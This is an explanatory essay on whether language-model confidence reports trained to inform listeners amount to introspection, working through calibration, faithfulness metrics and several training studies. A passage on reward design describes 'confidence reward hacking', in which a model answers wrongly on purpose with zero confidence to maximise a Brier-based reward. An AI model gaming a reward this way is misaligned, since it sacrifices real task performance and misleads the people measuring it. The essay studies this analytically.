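# Whether a confidence report trained to inform listeners can count as introspection

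## What is being asked when a confidence report is called introspective?

A confidence report states, in words or numbers, how likely the speaker's own answer is to be correct. Asked for the capital of Australia, a speaker might answer "Canberra" and add "I'm 80% sure". The addition seems to be about the speaker rather than Australia, and people usually take it for introspection. They assume the speaker has looked inward, found some doubt and put a figure on it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce the same kind of sentence, and developers can train them to produce it in a way that helps readers. The question is whether a sentence learned that way can still be introspection. It also arises for people, who learn from one another how to talk about their doubts.

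The "80%" might track the chance that the answer is right, measured by the share of the speaker's answers in this tone that are correct. It might instead track the speaker's internal uncertainty, such as how strongly "Sydney" competes with the chosen answer at the moment of speaking. Or it might track what the listener needs to hear. A rough guess is enough for a friend filling in a crossword in pencil, but a friend who is about to have the word engraved on a trophy needs to be warned of even the slightest doubt.

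These often move together, and people don't usually separate them in ordinary talk, but they can differ even in a sensible speaker. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, a review of how people and models judge and convey their own uncertainty, Steyvers and Peters (2025) point out that what looks like over- or underconfidence can be mathematically optimal given the payoffs. If confident errors carry a heavy penalty, a speaker does better to report a lower figure, which then matches neither the speaker's record nor the speaker's doubt.

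### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the speaker is right. In Steyvers and Peters's example, a speaker who reports 75% confidence over many trials is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are correct. Discrimination, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

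Both measures compare the report with the facts. Faithfulness compares it with the speaker's own internal uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave it a formula. They score every assertion in a response twice, from 0 to 1. Its decisiveness *D* is the probability that a reader would give the assertion on the strength of the response alone. Its confidence *C* comes from repetition: they put the same question to the model 20 more times, and *C* is the share of new answers that do not contradict the first. For *n* assertions,

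$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |D_i - C_i|.$$

A model loses points for hedging an answer that stays the same across attempts and for flatly stating one that changes.

A report can be perfectly calibrated and still unfaithful. For example, a speaker might answer 100 questions about capital cities and add "I'm 80% sure" to every answer.

| How the answer comes | Questions | Right | Internal confidence | Stated confidence |
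| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At once, with no rival | 60 | 60 | 100% | 80% |
| After wavering evenly between two cities | 40 | 20 | 50% | 80% |

Eighty of the 100 answers are right, so calibration is perfect. Yet the speaker understates their confidence in 60 answers and overstates it in the other 40. The listener cannot tell which answers to check, and the AUROC is 0.5. If the speaker had reported 100% for the 60 and 50% for the 40, calibration would still have been perfect, but the AUROC would have been 0.875. The opposite mismatch is also easy to find, as when someone who firmly believes that Australia's capital is Sydney faithfully reports being certain of a wrong answer. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) also distinguish calibration to the facts from calibration to the model's own uncertainty, which diverge whenever that uncertainty is a poor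 guide to accuracy.

The formula gives the flat "80%" a fairly high score of 0.76. The plain average depends on which levels of internal confidence happen to turn up, so Yona and colleagues also compute a version that weights all levels from 0 to 1 equally. A speaker who always sounds certain gets 0.5 on this version. The GPT and Gemini models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with a plain prompt, because the models never hedged. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives 0.5 as the score for decisiveness that has no relation to confidence, but unrelated reports can score higher. With equal weighting, a flat "80%" scores 0.66, since its average distance from a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 0.34, and a flat "50%" scores 0.75. Faithfulness in this sense is agreement between report and confidence, and a report can partly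 agree without depending on anything that varies inside the speaker.

### Using a doubt and reporting it

Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition, and they distinguish an implicit form from an explicit one. Implicit metacognition uses an internal signal to steer one's own processing, and it requires neither words nor awareness. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, give the example of a group of neurons in the visual cortex whose average firing rate may represent the length of a line. The variation among the neurons carries information about how reliable that representation is, and if the brain uses this information to weight the representation, that counts as metacognition. Rats show comparable behavior. Steyvers and Peters note that rats wait longer for a food reward after a decision in which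 their confidence is higher.

Explicit metacognition represents the signal in a form that one can report, as in "I'm not sure". In young children, it can differ widely from implicit metacognition. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* (Meyer, Proft and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that two- and three-year-olds look for more information when they lack it. But in the standard experiment, an adult hides one of several familiar toys in a box without letting the child see which, and children up to about six claim to know what is inside.

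Shea and colleagues argue that reliability signals are worth reporting because an unreported signal is useful only to the person who has it. The speaker's own learning processes can access the signal directly, but a friend's cannot, so when two people act together, the signal has to be put into a form they can share. In their example, one person tells another that his fix on a rabbit is pretty reliable at the moment, so that the pair can go by the better observer. Similarly, the friend who asked about Australia cannot take the pull of "Sydney" into account unless the speaker mentions it.

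Meyer and colleagues tested whether children explicitly admit ignorance at a younger age when a listener really needs their help. Three-year-olds admitted ignorance in 81% of the relevant trials in one study and 63% in another when a partner relied on their advice, compared with 43% in a version without a cooperative partner. Even 43% was higher than earlier experiments had found, so something besides the partner must have helped. The researchers call their evidence on the social explanation mixed.

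### What a language model has inside

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a token probability for every token in its vocabulary, which is the probability that the token comes next. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), the text calls for the capital of Germany, and a good model gives the highest probability to "Berlin", much less to "Bonn" and less again to "Paris". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

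The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. These lists are called hidden states. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the latest token (*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, 2025). Researchers with access to a model's internals can read and alter its hidden states.

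A model first learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training with a narrower aim. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes two forms: learning from example responses, and reinforcement learning, in which a reward makes some responses more likely than others. Both change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes one hidden state from another. A confidence report is communicatively trained if the feedback that shaped it depended on how well the report informs a listener. The listener may be a person, another model, or a scoring rule used in place of either.

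When a model outputs "Canberra" and then "I'm 80% sure", it generates the "80" in the same way as any other token. The probability of the "80" token need not be 0.8, and nothing in the mechanism forces the figure to match the probability that the model gave to "Canberra". Steyvers and Peters accordingly separate explicit confidence, which the model puts into words, from implicit confidence, which a researcher infers from token probabilities. They write that studies consistently find implicit confidence better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. However, a probability that a researcher reads off the output is not yet implicit metacognition, which requires that the system itself use the signal. Hidden states can also contain information about accuracy that the stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) locates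 this information along a direction almost at right angles to the one for stated confidence.

Most listeners have only a model's words to judge its confidence by. Steyvers and Peters report that people rely heavily on verbal signs of doubt and that models seem to give few, possibly because the people whose preferences guide fine-tuning prefer confident answers. Without those signs, readers who lack expertise may judge by superficial features such as the length of the answer. On the same tasks, people and models both tend to be overconfident, and their confidence can predict about equally well whether they are right.

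It is unclear what "the model's internal uncertainty" refers to. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write a long chain of steps before they answer. It estimates the model's internal confidence in each step in three ways: token probabilities; a measure that combines token probabilities with hidden states and carries doubt over from earlier steps; and resampling, in which the model continues ten times from the same point and a judge counts how often the new text agrees with the original step. It then compares each estimate with how decisively the step is worded. The rank correlation (1 would be perfect) was 0.45 for token probabilities, 0.21 for the hidden-state measure and 0.16 for resampling. Even the 0.45 may overstate how well the wording reflects internal confidence, because token probabilities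 follow the surface form of the text, which includes its wording. Gani and colleagues suggest that such models may have no single uncertainty signal for the words to express. If so, anyone who calls a confidence report faithful has to specify which internal state it matches.

The same measurements show that, in practice, accuracy can change a lot with little change in faithfulness. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 63% of a set of mathematics olympiad problems right and 6% of a set of expert-level questions, but its faithfulness score differed between the two sets by less than 0.03 on every gauge.

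### A provisional sense of introspection

As a working definition, a confidence report is introspective if it is accurate because it depends on the speaker's own internal state. This is close to the definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), which counts a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. The report only has to be accurate about the internal state, so a person who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and reports being certain because of that conviction, introspects successfully despite being wrong about the capital.

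The "because" matters most. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account listed brainstorming, imagery and revision, and claimed that the model had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They attributed the whole account to imitation of how human writers describe their work. The false claim exposes the problem in that case, but a true self-description can also fail to depend on what it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) only because its training taught it that sentence. With a different design and the same training, it would still say the same thing. Likewise, when the flat "80%" happens to match the speaker's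 doubt, it is accurate but doesn't depend on that doubt.

To count as introspective, a confidence report has to depend on the state it describes. For "I'm 80% sure", that means a state that carries information about whether "Canberra" is right. Dependence on just any internal state is not enough, because everything a language model outputs, including the elephant story, depends on its hidden states, just as everything a person says depends on the brain. Stronger senses of introspection add further conditions. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) also requires an advantage over outside observers, and Lindsey requires an internal representation of the state as one's own.

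### Two questions in one

Two speakers could both learn from listeners' reactions to report confidence, and both say "Canberra, I'm 80% sure", for different reasons. The first learned to say "80%" when another city also seems plausible to a certain degree. The second learned to say it whenever a question asks for a capital that isn't the country's largest city, because answers to such questions are right about four times in five. The listeners rewarded both for being informative, and both may be equally well calibrated over many such questions. If "Canberra" later comes to mind with no rival, the first speaker's figure will rise, while the second's will stay at 80%, which anybody who knew the question and the general record could have supplied.

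Does it matter how these speakers learned to make the report? Perhaps a sentence that exists because of its effect on listeners is a social signal and never a description of the speaker, in which case neither of them introspects. Or perhaps how they learned it only affects whether we should expect them to introspect, since a reward for informing the listener doesn't depend on where the information comes from.

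The other question is what causes the report now, which its wording alone cannot settle. The same problem arises for self-reports about things other than confidence. *Don't Ask* (2026), which studies models' numeric ratings of their own emotion-like states, grants that such a rating could come from the conversation and not from any internal state. The researchers therefore altered the internal states directly, and the ratings shifted as expected, which supports a causal link. They also found that asking for a rating disturbs the states being rated, so the number is a poor guide to what those states were before the question.

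The training record can show how a speaker learned to give a report, but finding out what causes the report now takes experiments on the trained speaker. If that speaker is a model that was never trained to inform listeners, the experiments show what causes its reports, but not whether such training would have strengthened their link to the internal signal or replaced it with something like the second speaker's rule.

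## How does training for a listener shape what a model says about its confidence?

Much of the training that makes models better at answering questions doesn't reward them for expressing doubt. Developers often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and gives "I don't know" the same zero as a confident mistake. Models trained this way tend to become overconfident. Developers who want informative confidence reports therefore also have to reward something besides correct answers. This could be the listener's reaction, the accuracy of a stated confidence number, or the match between that number and the model's own confidence, and these rewards can favor different reports.

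### Rewarding the listener's reaction

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained speaker models on the reactions of a listener model. The speakers, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 3, are now dated, but the method is still an unusually direct way to make a confidence report depend on its effect on a listener.

The researchers had Mistral-7B answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each, with some randomness so that the responses varied. The prompt asked for one or two sentences that reflected how confident the model was and why. The researchers then extracted the short answer from each response and checked it against an answer key.

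Mistral-7B also served as the listener. The researchers told it to pretend to know nothing about the world and to accept an answer only if it sounded confident. It still tended to accept answers it had generated itself, so they replaced the answer in each response with a placeholder, leaving the listener to judge only the surrounding wording. The listener gave a probability of accepting each response, and the researchers counted a response as accepted if that probability was above 0.66, the median in the training data.

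Every response was therefore right or wrong, and accepted or rejected. The researchers ranked the four outcomes as follows:

$$\text{right, accepted} = \text{wrong, rejected} > \text{right, rejected} > \text{wrong, accepted}$$

The ranking is deliberately cautious, since it treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one.

Suppose the model answers the question about Australia's capital once with "It might be Canberra, but I'm mostly guessing" and once with "It's Sydney, no doubt about it. I lived there for a year." The listener rejects the first response and accepts the second. A right answer that is rejected ranks above a wrong answer that is accepted, so the Canberra response is preferred in the training pair. This pair pushes the model toward both the right answer and hedging. If the second response had been "Sydney, I suppose, but I really don't know", the listener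 would have rejected it too, and the Sydney response would have been preferred, because hedging is appropriate only for the wrong answer.

The researchers collected 13,785 such pairs, divided equally among the five possible kinds of unequal pair, and trained the speakers on them with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO changes the model's weights so that preferred responses become more probable relative to the rejected alternatives. For a question *x*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a dispreferred response *y*⁻, it minimizes

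$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right).$$

Here π is the probability the model now gives to a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far π may move from π₀. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the training acts on the whole response, including the answer, the hedge, the tone and the story about living in Sydney.

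This procedure takes one label from the answer key and the other from the listener's reaction to the wording, and nothing in it refers to an internal state of the speaker. The researchers say all the sampled responses came from Mistral-7B, even in the experiments that trained Llama models. If so, the Llama models learned when to sound confident from another model's successes and mistakes. They may still have drawn on their own hidden states while processing Mistral's answers, but the feedback was about those answers rather than their own.

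Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the speakers on 1,000 new questions. They used the listener's probability of accepting a response as the measure of confidence, so the AUROC in this table measures how well the listener could tell right answers from wrong ones. The second number in each cell is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers across groups of answers with similar confidence.

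| Speaker | Before training | Trained on correctness alone | Trained with the listener |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 / 0.15 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.74 / 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 / 0.19 | 0.63 / 0.24 | 0.72 / 0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.80 / 0.14 |

On average, listener training raised the AUROC by 0.207 and lowered calibration error by 0.078. The baseline in the middle column favored right answers over wrong ones without using the listener's reaction. Listener training beat its AUROC by an average of 0.133, and the baseline did not change average calibration error, so most of the improvement came from including the listener's reaction. The exception was the chat-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, where the AUROC was 0.71 with the baseline and 0.72 with listener training.

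These figures come from the same listener model that supplied the feedback, so the speakers might have learned only what that model responds to. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore also recruited five people online and presented Mistral-7B's answers to them as those of a teammate in a trivia game. After they removed questions that the participants could answer themselves, 79 responses from the untrained model and 78 from the trained one remained. Participants accepted 32 wrong answers from the untrained model but only 17 from the trained one, a drop of 47%. They accepted almost the same number of right answers, 31 and 30. The test was small and covered only one model, but it suggests that the new wording informs people too.

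The researchers classified 100 responses by hand without knowing which model had produced them, and found that the trained model hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right. It could also be rude. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the untrained model said it was confident because it remembered reading about the attack in school. The trained model answered "December", put its confidence at 100% and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." We can't learn from either rationale how the model arrived at its answer. Listener training can make a model's confidence more informative without making its account of itself more accurate.

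The trained models also began to decline questions, although no response in the training data had done so. Mistral-7B gave no answer to 0.8% of questions before training and 25% after. The untrained model got 33% of the declined questions right, compared with 62% of the others, so the trained model tended to decline questions that were harder for it. This could be because the trained model detects that it can't recall an answer, or because it has learned which kinds of trivia question it usually gets wrong.

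### Scoring the stated number

A scoring rule can stand in for the listener. In the method of Damani and colleagues, the model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, an example of a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a speaker gets the best average score by stating the actual probability of being right. If that probability is *p*, the expected reward is

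$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term disappears when *q* equals *p*. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average if the model reports 80%, 0.60 if it reports 100% and 0.55 if it reports 50%. An honest report earns *p*² on average, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, an honest "80%" has an expected reward of −0.16, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, the best possible score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this exploit confidence reward hacking. It shows that adding a reward of 1 for correctness removes the incentive only if the weight on the Brier term is at most 1. At a weight of 2, an honest attempt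 with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.12, so a deliberate mistake with zero confidence still scores higher. The paper also reports that models sometimes exploit such rewards on practical datasets.

Even when rewards can't be exploited like this, developers can choose how heavily to penalize overestimates relative to underestimates. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that penalize a slight overestimate less than an equally large underestimate, and others that do the reverse. All of these rewards are highest when the stated confidence is exactly right, but the trained models tended to err in the direction with the lower penalty. The confidence a model reports therefore depends partly on how its developers weighted the two kinds of mistake. *RL-ARC* (2026), which continues work on these rewards, also uses confidence that the model states while it is still reasoning.

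Damani and colleagues applied their reward to Qwen2.5-7B. Their reinforcement learning method samples 32 responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The 20,000 training questions required the model to combine facts from different paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs for two thirds of the questions. They compared the trained model with the same base model trained on correctness alone.

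| Test | Measure | Correctness alone | Correctness and Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind of question | Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Average of six other datasets | Accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| | Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |

When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis of its uncertainty, its calibration error on the familiar kind of question rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. So most of the gain came from the reward, and a small part from the written analysis. On unfamiliar questions the model remained overconfident, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 100%.

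The reward depends on the stated number and whether the answer is correct, not on any internal state. The probability *p* need not refer to one either. As Damani and colleagues note, an answer once given is simply right or wrong, and a probability between 0 and 1 makes sense only relative to a predictor's limited information. The formula doesn't specify what that information is, so a predictor that knows only public features can satisfy it too. In Damani and colleagues' training questions, for instance, any reader of the prompt might notice a missing paragraph.

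More informative reports do earn a higher reward, though. The earlier speaker knew 60 capitals at once, wavered on the other 40, and got half of those right. Under this reward, saying "80%" for every question earns an average of 0.64 per question, while saying "100%" for the first group and "50%" for the second earns 0.70. A model that can detect its own wavering therefore has an incentive to use it, but only if the wavering adds information beyond what the model could infer from the question.

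Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier, starting from the same base model, to estimate confidence from the question and the written solution. It judged solutions from the model trained on correctness alone. On the kind of question used in training, its AUROC was 0.66, against 0.69 for the model that reported its own confidence. The gap was wider on the other datasets, at 0.58 against 0.68. But when they trained on mathematics instead, the classifier did better on mathematics, at 0.78 against 0.67. A classifier that reads only the text can evidently recover much of what the model's own report conveys.

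The researchers suggest that the self-reporting model may do better on unfamiliar questions because it uses the same hidden states to answer and to judge its answer. That would be a step toward introspection. They offer two other explanations, that reasoning about uncertainty helps and that the reports had to keep adapting as the model improved during training. The comparison can't distinguish among these explanations, because the classifier and the self-reporting model judged different sets of answers. Access to hidden states also wasn't enough to give an advantage. A simple linear readout of the answering model's final layer reached only 0.55 on the familiar kind of question, less than the classifier that read the text.

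### Rewarding a match with the model's own confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) reward faithfulness instead. Their models attach a confidence *c* to each sentence of a response, and the main part of the reward depends on how close *c* is to the model's internal confidence *g*. The researchers estimate *g* from repeated answers, as Yona and colleagues do.

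In their evaluations, another model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether each of 20 new responses is consistent with the original sentence. The inconsistency *x* is 0 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0.5 if the judgment doesn't apply, and the estimate is

$$g = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} x_k.$$

If 14 of the new responses agree that the capital is Canberra, four contradict it and two don't address it, the inconsistencies add up to 5 and *g* is 0.75. A stated confidence of 80% is then close to *g*. During training, the 32 responses that reinforcement learning already requires are also used to estimate *g*.

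The "metacognitive feedback" is an additional step. For each response, the researchers compute *F*<sub>gold</sub>, the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.10 of *g*. They also show the model its own response and ask how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that the stated confidence matches its internal confidence. This gives *F*<sub>pred</sub>. The accuracy of the self-judgment is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2.$$

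Let *f* be the part of the reward for faithfulness and *o* the rest, which covers right answers, calibration to the facts and correct formatting. A bar marks the average over all responses to the same question. The training signal for a response is

$$A = (o-\bar{o}) + \begin{cases}(f-\bar{f})(1+Z) & \text{if } f > \bar{f}\\ f-\bar{f} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A response that is more faithful than average gets up to twice the credit for its faithfulness if the model also correctly judged how faithful it was. This counts as communicative training only because of the component for calibration to the facts, since a listener wants to know whether the answer is right.

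On a scale where 1 is perfect faithfulness, the average score over ten datasets rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy also rose, from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. Reinforcement learning without the factor *Z* raised Llama's average faithfulness to 0.77 but lowered Qwen's slightly, to 0.51. Qwen's faithfulness rose from 0.53 to 0.75 on the dataset used for this training but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on a dataset about detecting false statements. So a reward for matching internal confidence doesn't by itself produce a general ability to report it.

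The full method did much better across datasets, though not all of the datasets were new to the models. Before the reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,800 of its own responses, drawn from all ten evaluation tasks and labeled with the estimated confidence of each sentence. This fine-tuning may explain some of the good results outside the main training set.

This reward refers to an internal state only indirectly, using agreement among the model's answers as a proxy. Agreement is a pattern in the model's behavior, and any outsider can measure it by asking the model the same question enough times. The model could also learn to predict agreement from public features, for example by assigning high confidence to questions about famous people and low confidence to questions about obscure ones. The results of Gani and colleagues also suggest that a report that matches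 this proxy may not match token probabilities.

The self-judgment has a similar weakness. A model whose faithfulness is usually close to 0.8 can get a *Z* close to 1 by always predicting 0.8. The researchers also tell the model in its instructions that it has "perfect privileged access" to its internal confidence, but the instructions don't give it that access.

### When the rewards disagree

Suppose a model answers "Sydney", then gives the same answer in 18 of 20 further attempts and "Canberra" in the other two. Its estimated internal confidence is 0.9. The table compares two reports it might give, assuming the listener accepts the first and rejects the second.

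| What training rewards | What enters the reward | "Sydney, 90% sure" | "Sydney, 20% sure" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listener's reaction | Answer key, listener's decision | Lowest rank | Joint highest rank |
| Correctness and Brier score | Answer key, stated number | −0.81 | −0.04 |
| Faithfulness alone | Stated number, agreement among repeated answers | Exact match | Off by 0.70 |

Training against the answer key favors "20%" even though the model gives the same answer nearly every time, so a model that learns to say "20%" must be relying on something other than the consistency of its answers. It may have learned that it often gets such capitals wrong, or its hidden states may carry information about the error that doesn't show up in its choice of answer, and either would earn the same reward.

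Faithfulness training rewards a report of "90%", which correctly describes the model's consistency but misleads anyone who wants to know the capital of Australia. Liu and colleagues also reward calibration to the facts, which favors a lower number in a case like this. The confidence the model ends up reporting depends partly on how much weight each reward gets.

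## How can a confidence report be accurate without access to internal states?

The rewards in the previous section depend on what a speaker outputs, and none of them depends on how the speaker arrived at its confidence report. This leaves room for the following argument:

1. Training rewards confidence reports that agree with how often the speaker's answers are right.
2. Public features, such as the topic of a question and the wording of an answer, predict whether the answer is right.
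3. A speaker can therefore learn to give accurate reports from public features alone.
4. The accuracy of a confidence report therefore doesn't show that the speaker introspects.

Even if the argument is correct, some trained speakers may introspect, but we can't tell that they do from their accuracy. How much this matters depends on the second premise, because if public features predicted very little, a highly accurate speaker would have to be using something other than those features.

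Recognizing that a question is about a capital city also requires an internal state. But that state would be the same whether the speaker knew every capital or none, so a confidence report based only on it doesn't depend on how unsure the speaker is.

### The best report from public features

Let *X* stand for the public features of a question and its answer, and let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Among all cases with the same features, some share of the answers will be right. Call this share

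$$p(X) = E[c \mid X].$$

A speaker that always reports *p(X)* is perfectly calibrated. The cases in which it reports 80% may differ in their features, but 80% of the answers are right for each combination of features, so 80% are right overall.

This is also the best report under the Brier score for a speaker that uses only public features. For any other report *q(X)*, the average penalty is

$$E[(q-c)^2] = E[(q-p)^2] + E[p(1-p)].$$

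To see why, we can write *q* − *c* as (*q* − *p*) + (*p* − *c*) and square it. For fixed features, *q* − *p* is a fixed number and *p* − *c* averages zero, so their product also averages zero. The average of (*p* − *c*)² is the uncertainty that remains once the features are known, and the speaker can't change it by reporting differently. The other squared term, (*q* − *p*)², is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove a general version for all proper scoring rules and any body of information, and stress that calibration is always relative to the information a predictor retains.

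Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about capitals and 30 of 100 questions about obscure dates. If it reports 90% confidence for every capital and 30% for every date, its reports are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for capitals and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for dates, so the average is 0.15.

The AUROC is also high. Pairing each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones gives 9,600 pairs. In 6,300 of them, the right answer is a capital and the wrong one is a date, so the right answer has the higher confidence. In 3,000 pairs, both answers are on the same topic and have the same confidence, so each pair counts as half. In the remaining 300, a right date has lower confidence than a wrong capital. The AUROC is therefore (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or about 0.81.

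This is about as high as the 0.80 of the best speaker that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained with a listener. Yet the model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones among either capitals or dates, and its AUROC within each topic is 0.5. All of its discrimination comes from reporting higher confidence on capitals, which it gets right more often than dates. A listener who doesn't know about this difference in accuracy can still learn something from the report, so a listener's reactions would also reward it.

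### What an internal signal adds

Now suppose the model also has an internal signal, such as how strongly one date stands out from the alternatives, that perfectly identifies the 30 dates it knows. It can report 100% for these and 0% for the other 70. This lowers the Brier score for dates to 0 and the average to 0.045.

| Basis of the report | Capitals | Dates | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
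| Overall record | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Topic | 90% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Topic and internal signal | 90% | 100% for 30, 0% for 70 | 0.045 | 0.95 |

Calibration is perfect in every row, so we can't use it to tell these speakers apart. Real measurements can show a similar pattern. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After recalibration, stated confidence had the lower calibration error, at 0.03 against 0.07. But it mostly stayed close to the overall share of right answers, and it was only half as good as agreement at sorting the questions into groups with different success rates.

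The improvement from an internal signal *Z* follows a general rule. If *p(X, Z)* is the share of right answers among cases with the same public features and the same signal, the best possible Brier score falls by

$$E[(p(X,Z)-p(X))^2].$$

This gain is the average squared distance by which the signal moves the best report. In the example, the signal moves the report from 30% to 100% for 30 dates and to 0% for the other 70. The average squared distance is 0.21 for dates and 0 for capitals, or 0.105 overall, which equals the difference between 0.15 and 0.045. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) uses the term "grouping loss" for this quantity, the loss from treating cases alike when further information would separate them. The rule is not specific to the Brier score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, under a logarithmic score, the gain is instead the information that the signal carries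 about correctness once the public features are known.

Training with a proper scoring rule therefore favors an internal signal only where it adds information to the public features. If the 30 dates the model knows all belong to famous events and the other 70 to forgotten ones, fame identifies the known dates as well as the internal signal does. A model that reports 100% for famous events and 0% for the rest has a Brier score of 0.045. A model that bases its reports on whether a date stands out from its rivals gets the same score, and so the same reward. Even where the signal would improve the score, training is not guaranteed to find it, since the formula compares the best reports and does not measure how hard they are to learn.

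### How well public features predict mistakes

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes a case much like the example of capitals and dates. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can learn to assign history questions a higher chance of error without detecting whether the model knows the particular answer. The paper calls this a domain shortcut. The form of a question also helps predict accuracy, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time.

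To measure such shortcuts, Seo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, without giving it any information about Llama's hidden states. The classifier's input came from a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and little factual knowledge, which turns a question into a list of numbers that summarizes its meaning. The classifier still reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

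The researchers then rearranged the dataset on which the outsider had reached 0.83, so that the training and test questions had no subject areas in common. The outsider's AUROC fell to 0.58. The AUROC of a probe, a classifier trained here on Llama's own hidden states, fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Much of the probe's earlier accuracy had evidently come from the subject of the question. But its lead over the outsider grew from 0.06 to 0.13, which suggests that Llama's hidden states carry some information beyond what the question provides. The size of that lead is uncertain, since a better outsider might have extracted more from the same questions.

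Some tests of self-knowledge don't require information about the speaker. Seo and colleagues criticize the SelfAware dataset, in which models have to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones such as "What is a happy life?" The correct classification is the same for a small model, a large model and a person, so a speaker can get a perfect score by understanding the questions.

Simple word counts can also predict whether a model's answers will disagree. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on five Qwen2.5 models to predict, before the model answered, whether ten sampled answers would disagree more than usual. They also trained a classifier using only counts of the words in the question. For 11 combinations of a model and a set of factual questions, they found the earliest layer where the probe did clearly better than chance. In nine of the 11, the classifier predicted disagreement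 at least as well as the probe at that layer.

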